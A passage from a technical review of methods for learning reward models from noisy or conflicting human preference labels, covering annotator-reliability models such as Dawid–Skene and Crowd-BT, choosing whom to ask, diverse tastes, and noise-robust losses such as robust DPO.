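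To find out whether a person ranks A above B, the learner supplements that question by having the person compare each item with a third item, C. If the person prefers A to C and C to B, that counts as a vote for A. If the person prefers B to C and C to A, that counts as a vote for B. Other combinations don't count. Suppose each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. If C is truly between A and B, the comparisons produce a correct vote 81% of the time and a wrong vote 1% of the time. If C isn't between them, votes for A and B are equally likely, at 9% each, so they cancel out on average.

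The learner can't determine for certain which items lie between A and B, so it draws R items from a voting set. This set contains every item whose comparison with A or B is still unresolved, including all the items between them. If it has fewer than R items, A and B are probably close in the ranking, and the learner skips whichever of the two it was trying to add.

The guarantee assumes that an item drawn from any voting set has at least a one-in-three chance of lying between the two. If a share p of answers is wrong, then with probability greater than

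1 − 2n log₂(n) e^(−(2/9)(1 − 2p)²R)

the method correctly ranks at least n/(2R + 1) of the n items. The average number of questions is at most proportional to R d log n. For 10,000 items, 10% errors and 95% confidence, R has to be 109, and the guarantee covers only 46 items. For 100 items, R has to be 72, and the guarantee covers less than one. A further theorem bounds the errors in an approximate ranking of all the items, and shows that the share of wrongly ordered pairs falls roughly in proportion to log(n)/n.

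Some of the assumptions are also hard to meet. Jamieson and Nowak can justify the one-in-three chance only until the learner first skips an item, and only if all rankings that fit the space are equally likely. Errors on different pairs must also be independent. If someone always favors longer answers, that bias will affect the comparisons with C too, and the votes will confirm the original mistake.

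Jamieson and Nowak tested the method on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were, where nobody could repeat a question. In a two-dimensional space with R set to 15, the method used 14.5% of the possible comparisons. Its rankings disagreed with 31% of the human comparisons, compared with 23% for the best two-dimensional fit to all the judgements. But the researchers had used the full set of judgements to place the sounds in the space, so a new application would first need another source for the positions.

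Gu and Xu cite a proof that when people can compare each pair only once, no method can reliably put a long list in exactly the right order at any error rate above zero. They also cite an algorithm that, for error rates below 1 in 16, places every item in a list of n items within O(log n) positions of its correct place.

### Voting on which reward functions to discard

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies tolerance of contradictions to neural networks. Its method, HSBC, treats every possible setting of the network's weights as a hypothesis about the reward. It collects answers in batches, usually of ten, and gives each hypothesis one vote for every answer consistent with it.

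HSBC assumes that at most a share γ of the answers in each batch is false. With γ at 20%, a hypothesis needs eight votes out of ten to survive. The true reward therefore survives as long as no batch contains more than two false answers, regardless of which answers are false or why. A strict learner would require all ten votes, so one false answer would eliminate the true reward.

This tolerance also lets more wrong hypotheses survive. A reward function with random predictions would pass a batch of ten 0.1% of the time if it had to match all ten votes, but 5% of the time if it had to match only eight. The learner therefore needs more batches to rule out the same number of hypotheses.

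The learner can't list every setting of a neural network, so it searches for 16 networks that pass all the votes so far. It searches with a smooth approximation of the voting rule, then replaces any network that fails the exact rule with a slightly altered copy of one that passes. It asks about a pair only if fewer than 75% of the networks agree on the winner. The agent then acts on the average reward of the 16 networks.

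Xie and colleagues compared HSBC with a baseline that used PEBBLE's reward learning, a common method for preference-based reinforcement learning. A simulated teacher supplied the labels, and the researchers randomly flipped some in each batch. The table gives the average true reward over five runs, as a percentage of what the same controller earned when given the true reward.

| Task | Method | No false labels | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
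|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | Baseline | 96% | 68% | 35% | 29% |
| Swinging up a pole | HSBC | 93% | 92% | 88% | 75% |
| Walking on two legs | Baseline | 94% | 89% | 85% | 59% |
| Walking on two legs | HSBC | 97% | 93% | 95% | 88% |
| Standing up (humanoid) | Baseline | 51% | 41% | 40% | 33% |
| Standing up (humanoid) | HSBC | 64% | 70% | 56% | 51% |

With 10% and 20% false labels, HSBC lost little reward on the first two tasks, while the baseline lost most of its reward on the pole task. The humanoid results varied a lot between runs, which probably explains why HSBC did better there with 10% false labels than with none.

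These tests suited the method because Xie and colleagues set γ to the actual share of false labels. Real errors would be spread less evenly. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a batch of ten contains more than two false answers 32% of the time, and the true reward survives ten batches only about 2% of the time. Requiring only five votes out of ten would raise that survival rate to 94%, but a random guesser would then pass a batch 62% of the time. Losing the exact true reward may not matter much if a similar one survives, but the guarantee no longer applies.

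Setting γ too high therefore seems safer than setting it too low, just as Nowak's search should assume too many errors rather than too few. On the walking task with 20% false labels, a γ of 30% made little difference to performance, while a γ of zero reduced it sharply.

### Should a label go to an old pair or a new one?

New pairs are usually better than repeated labels for comparing finished models. Dorner and Hardt proved that, with a large enough budget, the best way to find the more accurate of two classifiers is to collect one label each on as many examples as possible. A reward model that predicts winners is such a classifier. If each label is right with probability q, taking the majority of three multiplies the average measured difference between the models by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many pairs reduces random variation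 by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so the new pairs help more. The result can fail if label errors favour the worse model or if new examples are expensive to obtain.

The evidence on whether repeated labels help training is mixed. Dorner and Hardt cite one study in which repeated labels helped certain decision trees when labels were very noisy, and another in which new examples were better for fine-tuning language models at realistic noise levels. They also cite work showing that a correctly specified model learns more from the separate labels than from the majority label, which hides how close the vote was. But majority labels can be more robust when the model is wrong about how people answer.

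A learner can also decide case by case whether to relabel an example or label a new one. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) scores labelled and unlabelled examples on the same scale and collects the next labels for those with the lowest scores. The score reflects the classifier's confidence if the example is unlabelled; otherwise it is the probability that the current consensus label is right, estimated from the classifier and the annotators. Examples with few labels get lower scores, so the method doesn't keep relabelling an example on which many people have already disagreed.

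Goh and Mueller tested relabelling on a task where a robot chooses one of four directions, using 500 labelled examples, 1,500 unlabelled ones and simulated annotators. Allowing relabelling gave equal or better accuracy than labelling only new examples at every noise level, and they considered it vital when more than 20% of labels were wrong. But the learner without relabelling also used a different selection rule, so relabelling may not account for the whole difference. The simulated errors were also random and independent, which are the conditions where asking again helps most.

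The closest evidence for preference data comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to check and select preference pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model. By contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on just 290,000 pairs from the checked collection beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Quality can therefore matter more than quantity, but the checking involved much more than collecting second labels, so these results don't settle how to divide a fixed budget between relabeling old pairs and labeling new ones.

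If some labels go to old pairs, the most useful pairs to recheck are those where the answer contradicts a confident prediction. Suppose 10% of labels are slips and the model gives A a 95% chance of being the better option. If the person picks B, there is a 68% chance that the label is wrong. If the model had given A only a 55% chance, that would fall to 12%. These figures assume the model's confidence is justified, which it may not be after a few early errors. A second label from someone else is useful in that case too, because another vote for B would suggest the model is wrong.

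## Combining annotators who disagree or differ in reliability

A second opinion can make a label worse if it comes from someone less reliable. Suppose three people judge the same pair, and that they're right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right if the best annotator is right and at least one other agrees, or if the best annotator is wrong and both the others are right:

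0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.79

A plain vote is therefore right 79% of the time, and the learner would do better to listen only to the best annotator.

### Weighting each vote

Bayes' rule shows how much each vote should count. Suppose A and B start out equally likely to be the better option. An annotator with accuracy p picks A with probability p if A is better and 1 − p if B is better, so an answer for A multiplies the odds on A by p/(1 − p). An answer for B divides them by the same amount. If errors are independent, the factors from different annotators multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted vote. Each annotator's weight is

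ln(p / (1 − p))

The 90% annotator gets a weight of 2.20 and the others get 0.41 each. The two weaker annotators can't outvote the best one, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. It would take six of them, all disagreeing with the best annotator, to change the result.

A group can still beat its best member when abilities are closer. With accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70%, the weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85, so the two weaker annotators outvote the best one when they agree, and the weighted vote is right 83% of the time. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, which turns their vote for A into a vote for B. Their answers are as useful as those of a 70% annotator, as long as the learner's model treats them as usually wrong.

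### Estimating reliability without known answers

The learner rarely knows anyone's accuracy in advance, but it can work it out from how often people agree. In the first example, the best annotator agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. If errors are independent, two annotators' agreement rate satisfies

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

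The three pairs of annotators give 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the two values that involve the best annotator and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so p₁ is 90%. The same calculation gives 60% for each of the other two. The method needs at least three annotators, because two annotators have only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to determine two accuracies.

Dawid and Skene published the standard method for larger groups in 1979. It alternates between estimating the answers and grading the annotators:

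1. For each pair, take the share of votes for an option as the probability that it's the better one.
2. Grade each annotator by averaging the probabilities of the options they chose.
3. Recalculate the probabilities for each pair with a weighted vote based on those grades.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the three annotators judge 100 pairs and the results match their accuracies exactly. All three agree on 34 pairs, the best annotator disagrees with the other two on 18, and each of the others is the lone dissenter on 24. The best annotator's first grade is 34 × 1 + 18 × 1/3 + 48 × 2/3, or 72 out of 100, and the others each get 70. The best annotator therefore gets slightly more weight in the next round, and later rounds slowly widen the gap until the grades reach 90%, 60% and 60%.

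The full method estimates a separate accuracy for each annotator on each correct answer, so it can detect someone who favours whichever response appears first. Estimating these extra accuracies requires more data, though, and crowd workers often label only a small part of a dataset. In a music dataset used by Ahadi and colleagues, 44 people supplied 2,946 genre labels for 700 clips, less than 10% of the number they would have supplied if everyone had labelled every clip. Estimating one accuracy per person is safer with data this sparse.

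### Crowd-BT and the mirror-image solution

Dawid and Skene's method treats every pair as a separate question, so it can't use answers about A and B, and B and C, to predict a choice between A and C. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, fixed this by adding a reliability, η, for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, Crowd-BT, estimates the scores and the reliabilities together. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, then

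P(annotator picks A) = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

At a reward gap of 2, p is 88%. An annotator with an η of 0.9 then picks A 80% of the time, one with an η of 0.5 picks A half the time, and one with an η of 0.1 picks A 20% of the time. The fit ignores the answers of the second annotator, who is guessing, and reverses those of the third. An honest annotator's chance of picking A never exceeds η, however wide the gap, so the model gives each person their own rate of uniform noise.

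Every solution has a second solution that fits equally well. Replacing each score with its negative and each η with 1 − η changes p to 1 − p, so the formula becomes (1 − η)(1 − p) + ηp, which is the same sum in a different order. An honest crowd and a crowd of liars with the opposite preferences would therefore produce the same data. The three annotators above have the same problem, since 2p₁ − 1 could also be −0.8, which would make their accuracies 10%, 40% and 40%. More labels don't help, because both solutions assign the same probability to every possible set of answers.

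Chen and colleagues deal with this by starting every η at 1 and fitting the scores first, which leads the search towards the honest solution if most annotators are good. If most annotators may not be good, Chen and colleagues recommend setting the initial reliabilities from a few trusted questions that experts have answered. With twenty such questions, the estimated accuracy of an annotator who is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell honest people from liars but not to set precise weights.

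Chen and colleagues also suggest treating a pair as trusted if more than ten people have judged it and at least 90% agree. This is cheaper than hiring experts, but it again assumes a mostly honest crowd and would accept a mistake that nearly everyone makes as a trusted answer.

Information from outside the crowd can also rule out the mirror image. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) trained agents on both the reward from their environment and simulated trainers' judgements of whether actions were right. In a game based on Pac-Man, a learner that assumed trainers were 80% reliable did well when they were, but poorly when their true reliability was 60%, 40% or 20%. A learner that estimated reliability did well at all four levels. It could probably recognise mostly false feedback because the game's reward showed which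 actions worked.

### Choosing whom to ask

Crowd-BT can also choose the pair and the annotator together, but the pairs that are best for learning scores are poor tests of annotators. When two options have equal scores, every annotator picks each one half the time regardless of reliability, so the answer gives no information about the annotator. A reliable annotator nearly always picks an option that is clearly better, so asking about such a pair tests the annotator but adds little information about the scores. A learner that asks only about uncertain pairs may therefore never learn which annotators are reliable.

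Chen and colleagues' selection rule balances these two aims. Testing annotators too often wastes labels on pairs the learner can already rank, while testing them too rarely lets bad annotators answer the questions that matter. On real data, the method reached 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the total labelling cost.

Ahadi and colleagues assume that labellers' accuracies are known or estimated beforehand, and that each person can label only a limited number of items per round. They prove that giving the most uncertain items to the most accurate people minimises the highest error probability among the labels. This holds for any noise model in which errors become more likely with item uncertainty and less likely with labeller accuracy. Their full method, OLAS, also skips any assignment whose predicted error is above a limit, and collects only one label per item.

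In simulations, OLAS did far better than its rivals on some datasets. On heart-disease data, its F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.78, and the next best method scored 0.40. But the simulation made a label wrong whenever its predicted noise reached 0.2, and OLAS rejected labels with predicted noise above 0.2, so it could avoid nearly all the errors. Ahadi and colleagues acknowledge this overlap.

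The music data provide a fairer test, although most of the labels came from a fitted noise model because so many real ones were missing.

| How the learner chose clips | How it chose labellers | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| By uncertainty | By accuracy | 0.690 |
| OLAS | OLAS | 0.682 |
| At random | By accuracy | 0.677 |
| By uncertainty | At random | 0.671 |
| At random | At random | 0.650 |
| By uncertainty | Majority vote of several people | 0.577 |

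Choosing labellers by accuracy added about 0.02 or 0.03 to the score. The full OLAS method did slightly worse than simply picking uncertain clips and choosing labellers by accuracy, losing the large lead it had in some simulations. Majority voting did worst, partly because it used several labels on each clip and so covered fewer clips.

Each music clip has a correct genre, so skill helps with difficult clips. A preference pair may be uncertain because its options are equally good, in which case an expert's answer is no better than anyone else's. The rule would make more sense for preference labels if it ranked pairs by epistemic uncertainty. The rule also gives people with low estimated accuracy only easy items, so someone who starts badly by chance gets few opportunities to show they can handle hard ones. Ahadi and colleagues suggest reserving a small part of the budget for items outside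 each labeller's usual range.

### Why the most reliable person isn't always the best choice

Some models represent an annotator's reliability as a number β that multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. An annotator with a β of 0 guesses at random, and one with a high β almost always picks the better option. For any positive β, the error rate falls toward zero as the gap widens, unlike in Crowd-BT, so it indicates how wide the gap is.

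Suppose the learner knows that A is better than B but not whether the gap is 1 or 2. An annotator with a β of 4 picks A 98% of the time if the gap is 1 and almost 100% if it is 2, so one answer provides only 0.008 bits about the gap. An annotator with a β of 1 picks A 73% or 88% of the time, so one answer provides 0.026 bits. If the learner doesn't yet know which option is better, and the gap could be 1 or −1, the more reliable annotator provides 0.87 bits and the less reliable one 0.16.

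*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that uses this effect. The learner asked 100 random questions comparing restaurants on cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options, and could choose among 21 simulated teachers with β values between 0 and 4. For each question, it chose the teacher whose answer should most improve its estimate of the weights. Over 100 runs, it learned the weights more accurately than a learner that always asked the most reliable teacher. It chose reliable teachers early and less reliable ones later, as expected from the example.

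However, the learner knew every teacher's β in advance. Doubling all the scores and halving every β doesn't change the probability of any answer, so a learner can infer only the teachers' relative reliability from preference labels alone. The advantage of noisy teachers might also shrink if the learner could choose its questions, since it could estimate the gap between two options' scores by comparing them with other options.

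In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), the learner also decides when asking is worthwhile. Each day it either recommends an AI conference to a student or asks a professor which of two kinds of paper is more relevant, so each question means a day without a recommendation. Freedman and colleagues ran 20 versions of the task 25 times each, for 1,000 days per run. A learner that could choose which professor to ask earned more reward than one that got a random professor, and the one with random professors typically failed to identify the best conference.

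That gap is probably larger than it would be with real annotators. The three professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. With a relevance difference of 7, the professor with β = 0.01 picks the better kind of paper only 52% of the time, so two of the three were practically guessing. Choosing whom to ask will help less when all the annotators are fairly good.

### Raters who don't know enough

A rater can also answer carefully but have the wrong idea of what makes an option good. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater's competence with two numbers: β measures how consistently the rater follows their own beliefs, and λ measures how close those beliefs are to the truth. The rater's weights equal the true weights plus random errors with a standard deviation of 1/λ.

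In the toy chatbot model, the true weight on brevity is 0.2. A rater with a λ of 5 has a typical error of 0.2 in each weight, and so has a 16% chance of thinking that brevity makes answers worse. Asking many questions averages out errors from a low β but not those from a low λ, because the rater keeps applying the same wrong weights. Agnihotri and colleagues' algorithm therefore estimates the rater's weights and the true weights separately, and λ determines how far apart they can be.

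The algorithm starts with old preference labels and then collects new ones. In two small simulated control tasks, it lost less reward when the rater behind the old labels had a higher β or λ, and when there were more labels. The algorithm needs β and λ as inputs. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, tested a related method with the wrong values for these inputs. The method performed worse as the values got further from the truth, but it still beat the alternatives.

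These experiments used one rater at a time, so they don't test how to choose which rater to ask. The method could include several raters with different values of β and λ. If the errors in their beliefs were independent, the average of 25 raters' errors would be a fifth as large as one rater's error. Agnihotri and colleagues note that λ can also represent how closely a user's preferences match those of the general population. The same formula can therefore describe both a rater who is mistaken and one who wants something different.

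### When people want different things

Suppose half the annotators like short answers, half like long ones, and everyone follows their own taste 90% of the time. Short answers then win 50% of comparisons, as they would if everyone tossed a coin. The two cases can be distinguished only when the same person answers more than once. People with stable tastes give matching answers to two similar questions 82% of the time, compared with 50% for coin-tossers. To tell the cases apart, a learner therefore has to record who gave each label and ask each person several questions.

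Reliability models can treat this kind of disagreement as unreliability. If 60% of the annotators like short answers and 40% like long ones, Crowd-BT can explain the data well by treating short answers as truly better, with an η of 0.9 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority. It then reverses the minority's labels and counts them as further evidence for short answers, so the minority would have been better represented if they had given no labels. Chen and colleagues designed the method to recover a correct ranking, such as texts in order of reading difficulty, and it's much less suitable for matters of taste.

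An active learner can also waste many labels on a pair that divides annotators evenly. If the labels split equally, the 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer A is about 40% to 60% after 100 labels and 47% to 53% after 1,000. The extra 900 labels only confirm that people disagree, but uncertainty sampling still ranks the pair first because the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is still 50%. A learner that maximizes information gain should eventually drop the pair. However, if its model allows for only one set of preferences, it may keep choosing queries to find a compromise that nobody holds, as may have happened in Zhou and Biyik's test with crowd labels.

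### Keeping preferences apart

A group model gives each group of annotators its own scores. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it alternates between two steps. It estimates which group each annotator belongs to, then refits each group's scores. If one group chooses the short answer 90% of the time and the other 10%, someone who chooses it in four of five comparisons is 729 times as likely to belong to the first group, assuming the groups are the same size. With 60% and 40%, the ratio is only 3.4, so the learner needs many more comparisons from each person to identify their group.

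Freedman and colleagues describe several alternatives. Poddar and colleagues infer hidden variables for each user, which lets people differ by degrees instead of falling into a few groups. Pitis and colleagues give the reward model information about the context, since context may explain why people judge the same response differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues represent the population as a distribution, so a response can have a range of scores. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the response, but the distribution doesn't identify individuals, so the learner can't use it to decide whom to ask.

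There are good reasons to prefer a single set of scores. A system that gives everyone the same response needs some way to settle disagreements. Pooling also makes better use of a small number of labels. Fitting two equal groups separately leaves each with half the labels, which makes the errors in their estimated weights about 1.4 times as large. With only a few answers per person, a group model can also fit random errors as if they were differences in taste. For questions with a right answer, such as whether a summary matches its source, separate scores would only preserve people's mistakes.

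The main argument against pooling is that it hides a choice about whose preferences count. Freedman and colleagues report a proof by Shirali and colleagues that no single Bradley–Terry-style model can represent a mixture of different such models. Fitting one anyway produces a compromise, which under active querying depends on which pairs the learner asks about.

For example, suppose 55% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C, and everyone prefers B to C. If the learner asks about each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first and predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, although only 45% do. Uncertainty sampling would concentrate on the two 55–45 pairs. If the learner asks about each of those pairs ten times as often as about B and C, the fit puts A narrowly first, so the acquisition rule changes the winner even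 though people's preferences are the same.

When annotators' tastes may differ, it's therefore better to keep their preferences separate during learning and combine them afterwards with an explicit rule, provided each annotator answers enough questions. Choosing the rule is still difficult, and Freedman and colleagues call it an open problem in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

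### Labellers who share mistakes

Weighted voting and Dawid and Skene's method both assume independent errors. If five labellers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time, and adding more labellers brings it close to 100%. If instead some flaw in the responses misleads all of them on 10% of pairs, and they err independently on the rest, each can still be right 80% of the time overall. But the majority of five is then right only 89% of the time, and adding more labellers cannot raise that above 90%.

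Shared errors also distort the estimates of reliability. For example, a crowd might consist of three copies of an AI model that always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, and two people who are each right 85% of the time. Because the copies always agree, Dawid and Skene's method would estimate that they are almost never wrong. It would then rate the people by how often they agree with the copies, which is 64% of the time. The people would get low weights for disagreeing with the copies' mistakes, even though they are more accurate.

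CoAct, the method of Xu and colleagues, has a similar problem because it uses a language model's own answers as labels. The model answers each question several times, and CoAct treats the response with the most common final answer as the better one. This often works, since agreement among the model's answers correlated strongly with accuracy. But Xu and colleagues warn that a model can repeat the same wrong answer, and that training on such answers reinforces the faulty reasoning behind them.

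CoAct therefore uses some of its trusted labels on problems where the model's answers agree. It picks the problems whose internal representations in the model are least similar to those of problems the model has already solved correctly. On a set of school maths problems, one model's accuracy rose from 23.5% to 43.6% after four rounds, compared with 39.4% for the best alternative and 34.6% for random selection. CoAct also trained on the model's own labels and generated new problems, so these figures don't show how much the search for consistent mistakes contributed.

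Xu and colleagues also proved that adding AI labels helps if their errors are random. By their formula, adding 10,000 AI labels with a 30% error rate to 1,000 correct labels reduces the gap from the best possible policy by a factor of at least 1.6. That guarantee doesn't cover a model that consistently makes the same kind of mistake. Using several models might help, but models with similar training data could share mistakes, and CoAct doesn't test this.

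Questions with trusted answers can reveal whether any two labellers, human or AI, make the same errors. If each is wrong on 20% of the questions and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 4%. If both are wrong on 15%, most of their mistakes are shared, and counting them as two full votes would give those mistakes too much weight.

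## Loss functions that tolerate flipped preferences

The training loss determines how far each label moves the model, so changing the loss can limit the damage from wrong labels without collecting more labels. Let z be the reward gap in favour of the reported winner (in DPO, the gap in implicit rewards), and let p be the Bradley–Terry probability of that report. A loss's push is the rate at which it falls as z grows. A larger push means that one label moves the model further, and a negative push reduces z.

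### How strongly each loss reacts to a contradiction

The table shows the push when the model gives the reported winner a 1%, 50% or 99% chance.

| Loss | Formula | Push at 1% | Push at 50% | Push at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Label smoothing, set for 10% errors | −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p) | 0.89 | 0.40 | −0.09 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 − p | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
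| Squared loss (IPO) | (z − ½)² | 10.2 | 1.0 | −8.2 |

Cross-entropy is sensitive to contradictory labels. If the model is 99% confident in A, one misclick for B produces as large a gradient as 99 correct labels for A. Flipped labels therefore shrink the gap between the scores of A and B. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) gives the gap that DPO should end up with as log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the share of labels for A after any flips. With 10% uniform flips, a true gap of 5 shrinks to 2.1 and a gap of 0.2 shrinks to 0.16, so the better option still scores higher in both cases. If flip rates differ between pairs, the shrinkage also depends on each pair's rate. A pair with a gap of 2 and 40% flips ends up with a gap of 0.3, and above 50% the wrong option scores higher.

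Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the reported winner with 1 − ε, where ε is the assumed error rate. Applied to DPO, this is called conservative DPO (cDPO). When ε is 10%, it stops the model from becoming more than 90% confident, but it barely reduces the gradient from a label that contradicts a confident prediction. It also shrinks gaps that the flips have already shrunk, so the true gap of 5 in the example above falls to 1.5, compared with 2.1 without smoothing.

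Mean absolute error almost ignores confident contradictions. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study it under the name sigmoid loss. Its value for the observed order and its value for the reversed order always add up to 1. If a share ε of labels flips, the expected loss is therefore

(1 − ε)(1 − p) + εp = ε + (1 − 2ε)(1 − p)

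where p is now the probability of the true winner. This is the clean loss, 1 − p, multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another. The same model minimises both, and the learner doesn't need to know ε.

Nishimori and colleagues extend this result to annotators who flip one position more often than the other. Their extension covers someone who leans towards whichever response appears first, as long as the order is random. They also mention an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. Those flips occur only on pairs where GPT-4 did worse, and they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover noise that depends on the pair.

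Mean absolute error has two drawbacks for active learning. First, it gives little weight to labels that contradict a confident prediction, even when the labels are correct and the prediction is wrong. After the misclick in the toy chatbot example, the model gave a 14% chance to an answer that people prefer 60% of the time. A label for that answer produces a gradient of size 0.86 on the score difference under cross-entropy, but only 0.12 under mean absolute error. Second, minimizing mean absolute error doesn't recover the true preference probabilities. If 60% of people prefer A and the model predicts A with probability p, the expected loss is 0.6 − 0.2p, which is lowest when p is 100%. The model then picks the right winner, but its prediction doesn't show that the pair is a close call, which is information many acquisition rules use.

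IPO is a variant of DPO with a squared loss, and it reacts even more strongly to contradictions than cross-entropy. It limits the effect of flipped labels by pulling every gap towards ½, which keeps the model from reaching the extreme gaps in the table. On a pair with an obvious winner, the best gap is ½(1 − 2ε), or 0.4 with 10% flips and 0.2 with 30%. Uniform flips multiply every pair's best gap by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. If the flip rate depends on the pair, the factor does too, and the ranking may change.

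### The debiased loss of robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, looked for a loss on noisy labels whose average equals the clean loss. Write T for the cross-entropy loss on the true order and R for the loss on the reverse. Suppose the new loss is a times the loss on the observed order plus b times the loss on its reverse. The observed order is the true one with probability 1 − ε, so the average is

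[a(1 − ε) + bε] T + [aε + b(1 − ε)] R

For this to equal T, the first bracket must be 1 and the second must be 0. Solving the two equations gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), so the loss is

[(1 − ε) × loss(observed order) − ε × loss(reversed order)] / (1 − 2ε)

Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts a share of the loss computed with the preference label flipped, whereas label smoothing adds it. The derivation works for any loss, so it also applies to training a separate reward model or correcting IPO.

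The correction is right on average but makes each label's effect more variable. Flipping one label changes the cross-entropy loss by the size of the gap, and the robust DPO loss by that amount divided by 1 − 2ε. When ε is 0.3, the change is 2.5 times as large, so the variance caused by flips is 6.25 times as large. Dividing by a constant doesn't change which model minimises the loss, but it makes each training step bigger unless the engineer lowers the step size. Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound also implies that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO with clean data. That factor is 1.6 at 10% flips, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

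Robust DPO pushes the model toward each label harder than cross-entropy does, by ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at a 10% error rate and 0.75 at 30%. Flipped labels get the same extra push, so the method doesn't protect the model from any particular wrong label. It relies on the more numerous correct labels to outweigh the flipped ones.

The extra push also continues however wide the gap becomes. Several labels on the same pair can balance one another, but most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label. A network that can memorise individual pairs could therefore keep widening the gap in favour of a flipped label indefinitely. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their proof by limiting the size of the weights.

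### How robust DPO has done in tests

In the original 2024 tests, GPT-2 models wrote film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive they were. Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the training labels and gave the loss the true flip rate. Robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. With flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and IPO 0.82. With a separately trained reward model, the debiased loss scored 0.94, label smoothing 0.87 and cross-entropy 0.78. Robust DPO also beat ordinary DPO and label smoothing on dialogue data with no added flips, where the researchers set ε to 10% because that value worked best.

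Later comparisons are less favourable to robust DPO. Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot responses with AI-generated ratings, they flipped 40% of the labels. The model's responses then beat reference responses 55.5% of the time with DPO and 55.2% with robust DPO, even though robust DPO was given the true flip rate. Using mean absolute error as the loss raised this to 60.7%. That loss also led DPO by 3 points with no added flips, so the flips account for less than half of its 5-point advantage. The 3-point lead may come from errors in UltraFeedback's original labels, or the loss may suit this kind of training.

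*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compares several losses on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table gives each method's win rate against DPO trained on clean labels, averaged over three runs.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing, given the true rate | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
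| Robust DPO, given the true rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The last two methods treat each label differently, depending on how far the model contradicts it. RW-DPO is Luo and colleagues' own method. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) mixes the ordinary loss with a reversed loss and a loss for ties. Both also beat clean-label DPO when the researchers added no flips, with win rates of 52.8% and 53.8%.

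Luo and colleagues' simulations help explain why correcting for a single error rate helps so little. With random flips, robust DPO reduced the average relative error in the learned weights from 0.63 to 0.41, but the angle between the learned and true weights was 0.383 for both robust and ordinary DPO. The correction restored the size of the weights but left their direction unchanged, and in a linear model only the direction affects which option ranks higher. In DPO, the size also determines how far the language model moves from its starting point, which may be why robust DPO recovered a few points of win rate in the table.

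### When the selected pairs have more errors than the loss assumes

Robust DPO needs an error rate, and an active learner may choose pairs with a different one. If the loss assumes a rate of a and the real rate is e, its expected value is

[(1 − a − e) T + (e − a) R] / (1 − 2a)

Suppose 10% of labels in a random sample are flipped, but annotators flip 30% of labels on the pairs that the acquisition rule selects, perhaps because the responses in those pairs look alike. On the selected pairs, a loss corrected for a 10% flip rate has an expected value of 0.75T + 0.25R, where T is the loss under the true preference and R is the loss under the reversed one. Ordinary cross-entropy would have the same expected value at a 25% flip rate, so the correction only reduces the effective flip rate from 30% to 25%.

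Neither uniform noise nor natural reversals on close calls cause this mismatch. The clean Bradley–Terry loss already allows for those reversals, so an engineer who sets ε to a 25% disagreement rate would correct for them twice.

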